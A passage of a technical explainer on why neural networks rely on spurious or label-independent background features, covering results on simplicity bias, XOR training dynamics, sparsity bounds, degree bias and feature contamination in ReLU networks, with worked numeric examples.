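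In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues gave ResNet-18, a standard image network, pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network was biased towards the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. On Waterbirds, the background influenced the network more than the background's predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing patches of it or its colour made the network better at classifying birds against the wrong background.

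### Which feature the network learns first

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) study how core and spurious features compete during training. Their inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and most of their analysis concerns *parity* features, which are products of several entries. The network has to learn which entries matter. The core feature always equals the label, and the spurious feature equals it with probability p. A parity of four entries is much easier to learn than a parity of ten because, at the start of training, each additional entry weakens the gradient that would reveal the feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the list's length. For the spurious feature, the gradient is also proportional to p − ½.

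Suppose the network has learned the spurious feature and, as yet, nothing about the core. Its best score is then ln(p/(1 − p)) in the direction that the spurious feature indicates, which corresponds to a confidence of p. With the logistic loss, an example's influence on the gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives the wrong label. That probability is 1 − p for the proportion p of examples where the features agree, and p for the rest. The average is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), compared with ½ for a network that is still guessing. The gradient on the core feature is therefore weaker by a factor of:

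4p(1 − p)

This is 0.36 at p = 0.9 and 0.04 at p = 0.99. The core feature still grows, but more slowly.

The experiments support this explanation. Networks learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger, and the delay increased sharply beyond a certain correlation. Given an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at p = 0.99. When the correlation was strong, they also retained the spurious feature. Largely separate sets of neurons handled the two features, which helps explain why retraining only the last layer can reduce reliance on a spurious feature. With *staircase* features, however, which a network can learn one piece at a time, Qiu and colleagues saw the network learn the core and spurious features together.

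Their calculations assume a particular state of the network at the start of each stage. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar) analyzes a whole training run of a two-layer ReLU network without such assumptions. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the batch-by-batch procedure described in the first section.) Each example has d entries, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, the same exclusive-or (XOR) rule as in the staircase switches example. The third entry is the spurious feature, which equals the label with probability p. The remaining d − 3 entries are set by coin tosses.

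The third entry has an advantage because, unlike either of the first two, it helps to predict the label by itself. Training goes through three phases:

- **Alignment.** In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the third entry takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight, so that the neuron supports the label that this entry indicates.
- **Rapid growth.** The weights on the third entry grow exponentially. The exclusive-or weights grow at a similar percentage rate, but with an initial push smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on a typical input is simply the third entry.
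- **Suppression.** For most of the run, the weights on the third entry grow more slowly, and they hold back the exclusive-or weights.

The suppression has two causes. Once the network can use the third entry to classify most examples correctly and confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The neurons also lose the ability to compute an exclusive or, which requires the first two entries to affect whether a neuron's sum is positive. When the weight on the third entry is large, that entry almost entirely determines the sum's sign.

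LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third entry agrees with the label and to 0% on the others. By then, the network would have learned the exclusive or if the third entry were uninformative. But the proof requires the proportion of disagreeing examples to shrink towards zero as d grows. When that proportion is constant, their simulations suggest that the network can later learn the exclusive or if there are enough disagreeing examples. It still keeps the spurious feature, and, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, different neurons specialize in different features.

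How much a network relies on spurious features also depends on training settings, not only on the network and its data. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on spurious features across a range of datasets and architectures.

### A ranking of features in language models

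A 2026 experiment tested such preferences in text classifiers built on a language model, a program trained to predict text. In one case, every training passage in one class was computer code with Spanish text, and every passage in the other was English prose, so a classifier could separate the classes by language or by the presence of code. When the researchers then tested it on Spanish prose and on English passages with code, it sorted them by language.

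They repeated this with 37 text features, such as formality, capital letters and false statements. They trained on each of the 663 workable pairs in both possible combinations, which gave 1,326 contests. In every contest the two features predicted the training label equally well, so the winner depended on something like availability. They gave each feature a single number, its *feature strength*, like a chess player's rating. The difference between two strengths was meant to predict which feature would win and by how much.

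They tested the ratings by predicting the winner of each pair from strengths fitted to the other pairs. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs when they trained the whole language model, and for 96.5% when they trained only a linear probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's fixed internal representation. For linear probes, a feature's strength correlated closely with how much it changed that representation. This resembles the effect of magnifying a feature in Hermann and colleagues' data.

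The language of a passage was among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect one of these weak features could easily learn something else that happened to occur with it in the training data. An AI system carried out most of the experiments, and the researchers did not review its code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but put the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%.

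### Where the arguments need a link with the label

Each explanation requires N and Y to be dependent in training. In the table, p = 0.5 means a two-valued N matches the label half the time.

| Explanation | Step that needs dependence | What happens if N is independent |
|---|---|---|
| N adds information to C | The best predictor uses N | P(Y \| C, N) = P(Y \| C), so it has no reason to |
| Geometric skew | One group is much smaller and easier to fit | The groups are about equal, κ is near 1 and the bound on the weight is near 0 |
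| Statistical skew | Early training pushes the weight by 2p − 1 | The push is zero |
| Penalty on weights | N can take over part of the core feature's work | r = 0, so N gets no weight |
| Availability | N has a different average in each class | μ = 0 for N, and the leading term vanishes |
| Parity features | The initial gradient is proportional to p − ½ | There is no initial gradient, and 4p(1 − p) = 1, so no slowdown |
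| Exclusive or | Growth of the third entry's weight depends on p − ½ | The main source of growth disappears |
| Feature strength | Both features match the label in training | There is no contest, because only one feature fits the labels |

The exclusive-or model also has background features, the d − 3 coin tosses, and LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the weights on them stay comparatively small. However, the coin tosses average zero, whereas the background features in Zhang and colleagues' model all have positive strengths in training.

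There is also an exception among the linear classifiers. Independence removes the weight on N only if the input lists C and N separately. Nagarajan and colleagues consider an input with two coordinates, c and c + n, where c equals the label and n is +0.5 or −0.5 at random. Here n is a background feature. Both coordinates always have the correct sign in training, and the max-margin classifier uses both:

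score = 0.8 × c + 0.4 × (c + n) = 1.2c + 0.4n

Every training example scores at least 1 on the correct side. If n becomes −4 at test time, an example with label +1 scores −0.4, so the classifier gets it wrong.

Photographs mix features in this way because light and anatomy affect the same pixels. In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 picture, whatever its class, and made the line brighter at test time. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 27%. In another, they tinted most of their cat and dog pictures blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and species. Accuracy fell by at least about 20% when all the test pictures were green.

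They explain both failures by finding a quantity that does correlate with the label. For the line, this is the whole colour channel, which contains both the object and the line. For the tint, it is a component of the difference between two colour channels.

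## What a learner should do with a feature that says nothing about the label

A model can ignore a background feature without losing accuracy. For such a feature, P(Y | C, N) = P(Y | C), so the most probable label for a given animal is the same in any lighting.

Imperfect models can ignore it too. Let h be any classifier that uses both the anatomy and the light. Every kind of light comes with the same mix of animals, so the training accuracy of h is:

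sum over n of P(N = n) × P(h(C, n) = Y)

This is an average, so at least one value of n must do at least as well. A developer could give h that value for every picture, whatever the real light, and get a classifier that ignores the light and is at least as accurate. This classifier would be just as accurate in the garden, where the animals are the same. Ignoring a spurious feature, by contrast, can lower training accuracy, as in Nagarajan and colleagues' example with two noisy features.

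Using brightness can even raise the training loss. For example, the made-up rule muzzle + 2 × (brightness − 1) raises the loss on cats in slightly dim pictures.

### Rules that differ only on new data

A good rule may still depend on N. P(Y | C, N) is defined only for kinds of light that occur in training. For any other kind, a rule can give any answer without changing its training loss.

The red-pixel example shows how much freedom this leaves. Four rules fit training pictures whose top-left pixel is always red:

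| Rule | Cat, red | Dog, red | Cat, yellow | Dog, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the animal | Cat | Dog | Cat | Dog |
| Swap the answers if yellow | Cat | Dog | Dog | Cat |
| Always "cat" if yellow | Cat | Dog | Cat | Cat |
| Always "dog" if yellow | Cat | Dog | Dog | Dog |

If the pictures differ in ten yes-or-no properties besides the pixel, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of picture with a yellow pixel, and a rule can give each kind either label. That makes 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

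The second rule is the exclusive or of animal and pixel colour. Aaronson and colleagues point out that a neural network can represent it almost as easily as the correct rule, and compare it with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Call something "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald observed so far is also grue. Goodman argued that which idea seems simpler depends on the words people start with. People who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would find "green" more complicated, since they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards. Similarly, if a network's inputs were the pixel colour and the exclusive or, the second rule would need only one input and the correct rule would need both.

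Varying the brightness somewhat in training doesn't remove the problem. The rule 1.2 × muzzle + 2 × (brightness − 1) has zero hinge loss at every brightness from 0.9 to 1.1, but it labels every animal a cat at brightness 2.

### Preferring rules that use few features

Since the data cannot choose between these rules, the learner needs a preference of its own. Aaronson and colleagues study a preference for *sparse* rules, which use only a few of the input's features. Their main theorem requires this many training examples:

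m ≥ K × (d + k log n) / ε × log(1 / (δε))

- n is the number of features in the input, and k is the largest number of them that a rule may use.
- d is the *VC dimension* of the rules on k features. It measures their flexibility, as the size of the largest set of points that they can label in every possible way.
- k log n is the price of not knowing which features matter. There are at most nᵏ ways to choose k features, and k log n is the logarithm of that number.
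- ε is the error rate that the developer will accept.
- δ is the probability, also acceptable to the developer, that an unlucky sample breaks the guarantee.
- K is a fixed constant.

The price of the search is low: going from a thousand features to a million only doubles k log n.

The theorem assumes that the true labels also follow a rule in this class. Given m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every sparse rule that fits all of them has an error rate of at most ε on the training distribution. The same bound holds on any test distribution that preserves the joint distribution of the features the learned rule uses and the features that determine the true label. All other features can change arbitrarily without changing the error rate, because they don't affect whether the learned rule's prediction for a picture matches the true label.

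A learned rule can fail at test time even if the true rule's features stay the same. If k is 2, the class includes the swapping rule, which fits the training data perfectly. If every pixel is yellow at test time, the swapping rule is always wrong, although the animals have not changed. A learned rule can also fail when its own features stay the same. For example, a model trained in summer to predict slippery roads may learn to use only rain. Even if it rains exactly as often in winter, the model will miss the ice, because whether a road is slippery also depends on temperature.

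The true rule never uses a background feature, so the guarantee depends on whether the learned rule uses one. The theorem covers any sparse rule that fits the training data, however the developer found it. Aaronson and colleagues leave to future work the development of algorithms that find the right features.

They also prove a version of the bound for features whose distribution changes only partly. It replaces ε with rε, where r is the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability among events that are defined by the relevant features and have a test probability of at least ε. For example, if a learned rule uses darkness, and 1% of training pictures but half of test pictures are dark, then r is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and the developer needs at least 50 times as many examples. If no training picture is dark, r is zero and no number of examples is enough.

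A network rarely uses a few pixels and ignores the rest, so Aaronson and colleagues extend the result to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs. The extended result requires the two distributions to agree on the weighted sums that the learned rule and the true rule use. It is weaker for the present purpose because the made-up rule with the light term depends on just one weighted sum, of muzzle and brightness, and so is as simple as a rule can be by this measure.

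They used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained linear classifiers on Californians, using a penalty that set many weights to zero, and tested them on Texans. A stronger penalty left fewer of the 711 columns in use. The accuracies below are averages over the two income classes.

| Columns in use | California, held out | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
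| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The last 600 columns made almost no difference to performance in California but lowered it by more than nine percentage points in Texas. This fits the theory, but many of the columns may well be linked to income, so the experiment doesn't separate background features from spurious ones. Aaronson and colleagues describe the result as an association between sparsity and OOD performance.

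### What networks do with an input that never varied

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, tested a formal version of the red pixel. Every input is +1 or −1, and one input stays at +1 throughout training but varies at test time. With this encoding, an exclusive or is a product, up to its sign, so the choice is between "animal" and "animal × pixel". They proposed that networks tend to learn the rule of lower *degree*, the one that multiplies fewer inputs together, which here would be "animal".

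However, even a linear model can give weight to the frozen input. Suppose the target is muzzle + 1. The model has an adjustable constant term, and the frozen pixel equals 1 in every training example, so gradient steps change the constant and the pixel's weight by the same amount. If both start near zero, both end near ½. When the pixel changes to −1, its contribution cancels the constant, and the model predicts muzzle instead of muzzle + 1. The effect shrank when Abbe and colleagues used deeper linear networks or smaller starting weights.

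A follow-up, *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023), contains proofs of the low-degree preference for several simple models. In experiments, a standard Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) shared it. One variant did not always do so. In this variant each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and the network gets no explicit position markers. The researchers trained it on the product of two inputs out of sixteen, with one of the two frozen, and tried eight placements. The frozen input had little influence in six of them. In the worst case, the average learned function, written in terms of the pixel example, was:

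0.45 × animal + 0.55 × animal × pixel

If the pixel changes to −1, this becomes −0.10 × animal, which has the wrong sign for every picture. Abbe and colleagues consider this variant an unnatural choice for such tasks, but it shows that ordinary training can produce something close to the swapping rule.

Other results suggest that the preference depends on the architecture and the data encoding. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a Transformer that learned to check whether all its input bits were 1, including five that never varied in training. A lowest-degree rule would have ignored those five, but a rule that covers every bit is apparently easier for a Transformer to represent. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that the preference can also fail when inputs take more than two values and the developer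 encodes them as plain integers. Goodman's objection therefore has a practical counterpart, since what counts as simple depends on the learner.

### Training that compresses

A different argument is that training removes useless information by itself. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove this for an idealized kind of training called the *information bottleneck*. Let z be a network's internal representation of an input x, and let I(a; b) be the *mutual information* of a and b, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The loss is:

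I(x; z) − β × I(z; Y)

The first term penalizes all the information that z retains, and the second rewards information that helps predict the label. Ahuja and colleagues' variant of invariant risk minimization uses a related penalty. The theorem assumes that all training data comes from one domain, such as X-rays, that the domain features N are independent of the class features, and that the class features determine the label. Under these assumptions, among representations that keep all the information about the label, those with the lowest loss satisfy I(N; z) = 0.

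With equally many cats and dogs, the label contains one bit of information. A representation that stores only the animal also has one bit, and its loss is 1 − β. One that also stores whether the lamp was dim or bright has two bits but predicts the label no better, so its loss is 2 − β. Storing the exclusive or of animal and lamp takes only one bit, but that bit gives no information about the label.

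However, the theorem concerns information within the training distribution, so it doesn't rule out the failures described above. For example, let z be the one-bit answer of the made-up rule with the light term. Indoors, z always matches the animal, so it carries no information about the light and has the lowest possible loss. This representation satisfies the theorem but fails outdoors, where z is always "cat".

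Yang and colleagues studied another problem, detecting inputs from a foreign domain, where losing domain information is harmful. They used DINOv2, an image network pretrained on very varied pictures, with a detector that compares each new image's representation with those of the training images. They set the detector to accept 95% of images from the training domain. With the original network, it wrongly accepted 0.9% of images from foreign domains, averaged over ten datasets. After they trained the network further on each single-domain task, it wrongly accepted 25.4%.

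The extra training evidently made domain information harder to use, but the detector still caught about three quarters of the foreign images, so the loss was far from total. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not happen in practice and that their experiments don't show that I(N; z) is zero. A detector can also do badly because it uses the remaining information poorly.

### Memorizing noise

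The optimality argument is about distributions, but a model learns from a finite sample. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli analyze models that fit every training example exactly. To test whether a model has memorized the random border around a training picture, they keep the border, replace the picture, and check whether the output still correlates with the original label.

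Their explanation compares the trained model with one that never saw this example. Suppose the label is 1 and the second model predicts 0.4. Adding the example to the training set must then raise the prediction for it by 0.6. A fraction γ of that correction carries over to any input with the same border. If γ is 0.25, the output for the border around an unrelated picture rises by 0.15, although the border contains no information about the label. For the whole training distribution this leads to the bound:

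covariance of output and original label ≤ γ × √(R × variance of the label)

R is the model's mean squared error on new examples from the same source. Bombari and Mondelli call the carried-over fraction the *feature alignment*. They prove that it settles near a positive constant in two kinds of model, under assumptions that include having many more parameters than examples. One is a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer. The other is a wide network treated as linear in its weights near their starting values. In the second model, γ depends on the share of the input that is noise and on the activation function, the non-linear function that each neuron applies. When noise makes up half the input, γ is 0.25 for one activation function they tested and 0.004 for another.

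With more training examples, the models became more accurate on new pictures and recovered fewer labels from the borders alone. Bombari and Mondelli saw this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and in ordinary trained networks as well as the two simplified models.

A model can retain a background feature by memorizing it, but memorization doesn't explain why the app fails in sunlight. A memorized border does harm when it reappears around a different picture, whereas sunlight never appeared in the app's training photographs. Adding more indoor photographs would reduce memorization but would still give the app no examples of sunlight.

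### Reaching the optimum slowly

Training can end with the weight on N far from zero, even when the best weight is exactly zero. For example, a model might compute the score a × muzzle + w × (brightness − 1), where brightness is 0.9 or 1.1 equally often. If the loss is half the squared difference between score and label, the best weights are a = 1 and w = 0. The gradient for a is a − 1, but the gradient for w is only 0.01 × w, because brightness varies so little. With a step size of 0.1, each step moves a 10% of the way to its best value and w only 0.1% of the way.

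If w starts at 2, it is still 1.2 after 500 steps, while a is almost 1. Indoors, the light changes each score by only 0.12, every label is correct, and the average loss is 0.007. Outdoors, at brightness 2, a dog scores −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, so the app labels it a cat.

In this example w only decreases, so the failure comes from a starting weight that was far too large. Developers normally start with small random weights. A background feature that starts with a small weight could cause this kind of failure only if gradient steps increased that weight. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens in ReLU networks even when every step uses fresh examples.

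## How training can build label-independent features into a network

Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient steps raise the weights on background features in a two-layer ReLU network, even with weight decay. They also proved that in a linear network the same steps leave those weights near their starting values. The results differ because ReLU neurons switch off for one of the two classes.

### The data and the network

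An input x in their model is a list of d numbers built from d₀ features. Each feature j has a fixed direction mⱼ in the space of inputs, with length 1 and at right angles to all the others, and a random strength zⱼ. An example with label y is:

x = (sum over core features of y × zⱼ × mⱼ) + (sum over background features of zⱼ × mⱼ)

The labels +1 and −1 (say, cats and dogs) are equally common, and the strengths are independent of each other and of the label. At test time, only the background strengths change. They lie between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1.

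This setup excludes the other explanations. The background features are independent of the label, so there is no spurious correlation. The core features determine the label exactly, so a model has no noise to compensate for. Because the directions are at right angles, a weighted sum of the inputs can detect any core feature without responding to any background feature. This was not possible in Nagarajan and colleagues' example, where c and n shared a coordinate. Each gradient step uses a fresh batch of examples, which rules out the memorization that Bombari and Mondelli analyze.

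The network has m neurons and no constant terms:

score = sum over neurons k of aₖ × ReLU(wₖ · x)

Here wₖ · x is the neuron's pre-activation. Each output weight aₖ is set randomly to +1/m or −1/m and stays fixed, so training adjusts only the first layer, which starts from small random weights. Training uses the hinge loss with a little weight decay. A neuron with a positive output weight raises the score, so we can call it a cat neuron, and we can call one with a negative output weight a dog neuron.

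### A training run with two neurons

The mechanism already appears in a much smaller case. (The example is a derivation from the training rule and does not come from the paper.) Let u be a single core direction and v a single background direction, at right angles and of length 1, with:

x = y × u + b × v

In training, b is always 1, so every cat input is u + v and every dog input is −u + v. The network has one cat neuron with output weight +1 and one dog neuron with output weight −1.

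The hinge loss gives a simple update rule. When a picture has a positive loss and activates the cat neuron, a gradient step adds a multiple of the picture to the neuron's weights if the picture shows a cat, and subtracts a multiple if it shows a dog. A picture that doesn't activate the neuron doesn't change its weights.

Suppose both neurons start at 0.02v, the step size is 0.1, and half the pictures show cats. The cat neuron then develops as follows:

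1. In the first step its pre-activation is 0.02 for both animals, so both count. The cats add 0.05(u + v) and the dogs subtract 0.05(−u + v). The background parts cancel, and the weights become 0.1u + 0.02v.
2. A dog now gives a pre-activation of −0.1 + 0.02 = −0.08, which the ReLU turns into zero. In the second step only the cats count. They add 0.05(u + v), and nothing cancels the background part.
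3. The next eight steps do the same. The weights end at 0.55u + 0.47v, where a cat scores 1.02 and has zero loss.

The dog neuron ends at −0.55u + 0.47v. With smaller steps and smaller starting weights, the two neurons approach (u + v)/2 and (−u + v)/2. Both have a positive weight on the background.

For a cat, the pre-activations of the cat and dog neurons are (1 + b)/2 and (−1 + b)/2. When b is between −1 and 1, the dog neuron outputs zero for cats and the cat neuron outputs zero for dogs, so the score is y × (1 + b)/2.

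| b | Score of a cat | Score of a dog | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The background scales the score up or down. In the made-up rule with the light term, brightness instead added the same amount to every score, so the rule misclassified dogs as cats.

Without the ReLU, the network is linear and every picture contributes to every training step, so the background parts cancel each time and the network learns only u. After five steps the neurons are at 0.5u + 0.02v and −0.5u + 0.02v. The leftover 0.02v cancels in the score, which equals y whatever the value of b.

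Published theorems support the endpoint of the ReLU run. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, studied data in which the product x · x′ is positive for any two examples of the same class and negative for any two of different classes. With small starting weights, a logistic or exponential loss and some further conditions, each active neuron turns towards the max-margin direction of its own class alone. For a class with a single example, that direction is the example itself. At b = 1 the product of a cat and a dog is −1 + 1 = 0, which just misses the requirement that it be negative, but any b slightly below 1 meets it. *When Will Gradient Methods Converge to Max-margin Classifier under ReLU Models?* (2018) contains a similar result for networks whose output weights are fixed, as they are here.

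The example also shows why weight decay doesn't help. It shrinks the weights on u and v by the same fraction, so their ratio stays the same. It even favours the contaminated solution, whose neurons have smaller norms. Neurons at u and −u would fit the training pictures just as well and would ignore b, but each has a norm of 1, compared with 0.71 for (u + v)/2.

### The gradient on a background feature

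In the full model, a gradient step moves a neuron's weight on background feature j in proportion to:

average of zⱼ over own-class examples that activate the neuron − the same for the other class

(An example that doesn't activate the neuron counts as zero in these averages.) This is the paper's Equation 7 in words. For a core feature, the two terms add instead, because the label appears once in the input and once in the gradient of the loss, and y × y = 1.

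A simplification makes the comparison easier. Let p be the share of a neuron's own class that activates it, q the share of the other class, and μ the average strength of the feature. With many features, whether a neuron is active hardly depends on any one of them, so early in training, while every example still has a positive loss, the pushes are approximately proportional to:

core: μ × (p + q)

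background: μ × (p − q)

| Own class active (p) | Other class active (q) | Background push as a share of core push |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 |

A neuron learns only core features if it responds equally to both classes. If it responds to just one class, it learns core and label-independent features equally fast, even though only the core features are useful.

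Training widens the gap between p and q. Dog examples that activate a cat neuron lower its pre-activation on dogs until it stops activating for them. Those examples then contribute no gradient, so they can no longer cancel the background that the cat examples add. In a linear network, p and q are always 1, and the background push is zero. Hermann and colleagues found a similar divide between linear and nonlinear models in how much they favour easily available features.

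A background weight raises a neuron's pre-activation on both classes, so if the background were too strong, the cat neuron would keep responding to dogs. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using fewer background features than core ones, by a factor that grows like log d₀. The effect probably does not depend on this restriction. In the two-neuron case with b = 1.5 in training, dogs do keep activating the cat neuron and push its background weight down, but only until its pre-activation on dogs is about zero. The neuron's weights settle near 0.5u + 0.33v, so the core and the background still each supply half of a cat's score.

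### The four theorems

The theorems describe what happens as d₀ grows. Θ(1) means a quantity that stays between two positive constants, o(1) means a quantity that shrinks to zero, and O(…) means an upper bound up to a constant factor. A tilde, as in Θ̃(1), means logarithmic factors are left out. All four results hold with high probability over the random starting weights, and the first two apply to a fixed fraction of the neurons for each class.

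Theorem 4.1 establishes activation asymmetry. From about m/(η√d) steps onwards, where η is the step size and logarithmic factors are again left out:

P(neuron active | own class) = 1 − O(1/√d₀)

P(neuron active | other class) = o(1)

Theorem 4.2 establishes feature contamination. After about m/(ηd₀) steps, a neuron for class y satisfies:

sum over core features of μⱼ × (w · mⱼ) = y × Θ(1)

sum over background features of μⱼ × (w · mⱼ) = Θ̃(1)

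Apart from the sign y, these sums are what the two kinds of feature contribute to the neuron's average pre-activation. The second sum does not contain y, so both cat neurons and dog neurons acquire positive background weights.

As a result, after slightly more training (by a logarithmic factor), the average hinge loss is o(1) on the training distribution but Θ̃(1) on the worst test distribution that the model allows (Theorem 4.3).

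If the network is linear and the other conditions are unchanged, every background weight has magnitude at most Õ(1/√d), roughly its initial size (Theorem 4.4).

The proof does not follow every neuron. It picks out those that, by luck, start with a clearly positive average pre-activation on the class that their output weight supports, and shows that this advantage lasts. A pre-activation is a sum of many independent terms, so its distribution is close to a normal curve, and its average and spread determine how often the neuron is active. (The lemma for this step assumes that a neuron's weights on all features are of similar size. Random starting weights don't strictly satisfy that, since a few will be close to zero, but the normal approximation holds for typical random weights anyway.)

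A related result suggests that the first half of the mechanism is not specific to this model. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyzes two-layer ReLU networks trained on data in which each class consists of several clusters. A network could use a separate neuron for each cluster, which would make it robust to small deliberate changes in the input. Gradient descent instead gives each neuron roughly the average of all the cluster centres in its class. With k clusters, this reduces the change needed to fool the network by a factor of about √k. The neurons again add up whatever their own class's examples contain, although here the features predict the label and so are not background features. When Li and colleagues trained the network to predict each example's cluster and not just its class, it learned the clusters separately.

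### Simulations

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks of 256 neurons on data from their model, with 32 core features, 32 background features and 256 input dimensions. They drew every feature's strength uniformly between 0 and 1 in training, but drew the background strengths uniformly between −1 and 0 at test time. They used batches of 1,000 examples and set both the step size and the weight decay to 0.001.

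The ReLU network's training loss quickly approached zero, while its test loss stayed high. The gap between its neurons' activity on the two classes widened, and each of ten randomly chosen neurons came to have a positive average pre-activation on at most one class. The weights on both kinds of feature grew. In the linear network, the background weights did not grow, and the training and test losses both became small.

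The theorems require d to grow at least as fast as d₀^2.01, which for 64 features would be about 4,270 dimensions if the hidden constant were 1. They also require the number of background features to keep shrinking relative to the number of core features. The simulation was well outside this range, with 256 dimensions and equal numbers of core and background features, but the contamination still appeared. Those two conditions therefore seem to make the proof easier rather than being necessary for the contamination.

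Having equal numbers of core and background features also makes the shift severe. Thirty-two uniform strengths add up to 16 on average, so if a neuron had the same weight on all 64 features, −16 from the background would cancel +16 from the core at test time, and the neuron's average pre-activation would fall to zero. In practice the background weights should end up somewhat smaller than the core weights, because a neuron with equal weights would still respond to some examples of the other class during training.

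In a second experiment, the network had to output the strengths of the core features instead of the label. Those strengths are an ideal representation for new data because they contain no background information. The ReLU network again accumulated background weights and had a large test loss, while the linear network again accumulated none. So neurons can pick up background information even when the target they compute contains none. Zhang and colleagues designed this as a small version of their experiments on copying representations from one deep network to another.

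A third set of experiments relaxed several assumptions at once. The two classes differed in the overall size of the core part, with radii of 1 and 2, so no linear rule could separate them. Both layers were trainable and had constant terms, and the optimizer was AdamW, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each weight. Zhang and colleagues tried ReLU, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), and the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh as activation functions. With all four, background weights grew and the test loss was large.

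Neurons with a sigmoid or tanh never switch off completely, so "active" needs a more general meaning. The slope of the activation function at the neuron's pre-activation replaces the ReLU's on-or-off factor in the gradient. By the same algebra, the push on a background weight is then proportional to μ times the difference in average slope between the two classes. A sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a neuron in its steep part for cats and its flat part for dogs behaves much like a ReLU that is inactive for dogs. A linear neuron has the same slope everywhere, so this push is zero. This explanation comes from a derivation rather than an experiment, but it fits the pattern of the results.

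### A large loss without a single error

The theorem on test performance concerns hinge loss, which can be large even when every predicted label is correct. In the two-neuron example, no value of b flips the sign of the score. Accuracy is 100% at b = −0.5. When b is −1 or lower, both neurons output zero, so every score is zero and the network predicts neither label.

The full model behaves in much the same way. Reversing the background lowers the pre-activation of both the neurons for the correct class and the opposing neurons, which were already nearly inactive. The correct class therefore loses support without the wrong class gaining any. Like the theorem, the simulations report losses, so neither shows that the network makes many mistakes.

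Weak scores do make mistakes easier. Suppose the two-neuron network also has a constant term of −0.3 in its score. With the background at its training value, cats score 0.7 and dogs −1.3, which are both correct. At b = −0.5, cats score −0.05 and dogs −0.55, so the network labels every animal a dog. The constant term was harmless before, but feature contamination has shrunk the cats' score so much that the constant now changes its sign. Contamination lowers accuracy only when combined with something like this constant term or with a disturbance in the core features themselves.

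The logarithmic factors hidden in Θ̃(1) raise a more technical doubt. A step changes any one weight by at most about η/m, and training lasts about m√(log m)/(ηd₀) steps, so each learned background weight is at most of order √(log m)/d₀. There are about d₀/log d₀ background features. Reversing all of them therefore changes the score by at most of order:

√(log m) / log d₀

In the model, m grows no faster than a fixed power of d₀, so this is roughly 1/√(log d₀), which shrinks to zero. Under the paper's assumptions, the test loss therefore also tends to zero as the number of features grows, and the two bounds don't separate training loss from test loss in the limit. This is consistent with the theorem as stated, because a quantity like 1/log d₀ is both o(1) and Θ̃(1).

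The shrinkage is very slow, with 1/√(log d₀) equal to 0.49 for 64 features and 0.27 for a million. It comes entirely from the assumption that background features become rarer, which the proof makes only to ensure that the core features outweigh them. A fixed ratio, such as one background feature for every four core features, would probably work equally well and remove the shrinkage. The published argument for the test loss is a few lines long and shows that the score falls, but it does not explicitly show that the score falls below 1. That is plausible, because the hinge loss stops pushing scores up once they pass 1.

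### Backgrounds that average zero

The push on a background weight is proportional to μ, the feature's average strength in training. If that average is zero, the main term in Equation 7 vanishes no matter how asymmetric the neurons are. Developers commonly make it zero by subtracting the average from their inputs before training. In the two-neuron example, subtracting the average background removes v from the training pictures, and the neurons end up along u and −u.

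The result is the same when the background varies around zero, for example when b is +0.9 or −0.9, equally often for cats and dogs. These data satisfy the conditions on products in Min and colleagues' theorem. The max-margin direction for the cats is u alone, so the background weight becomes negligible relative to the core weight.

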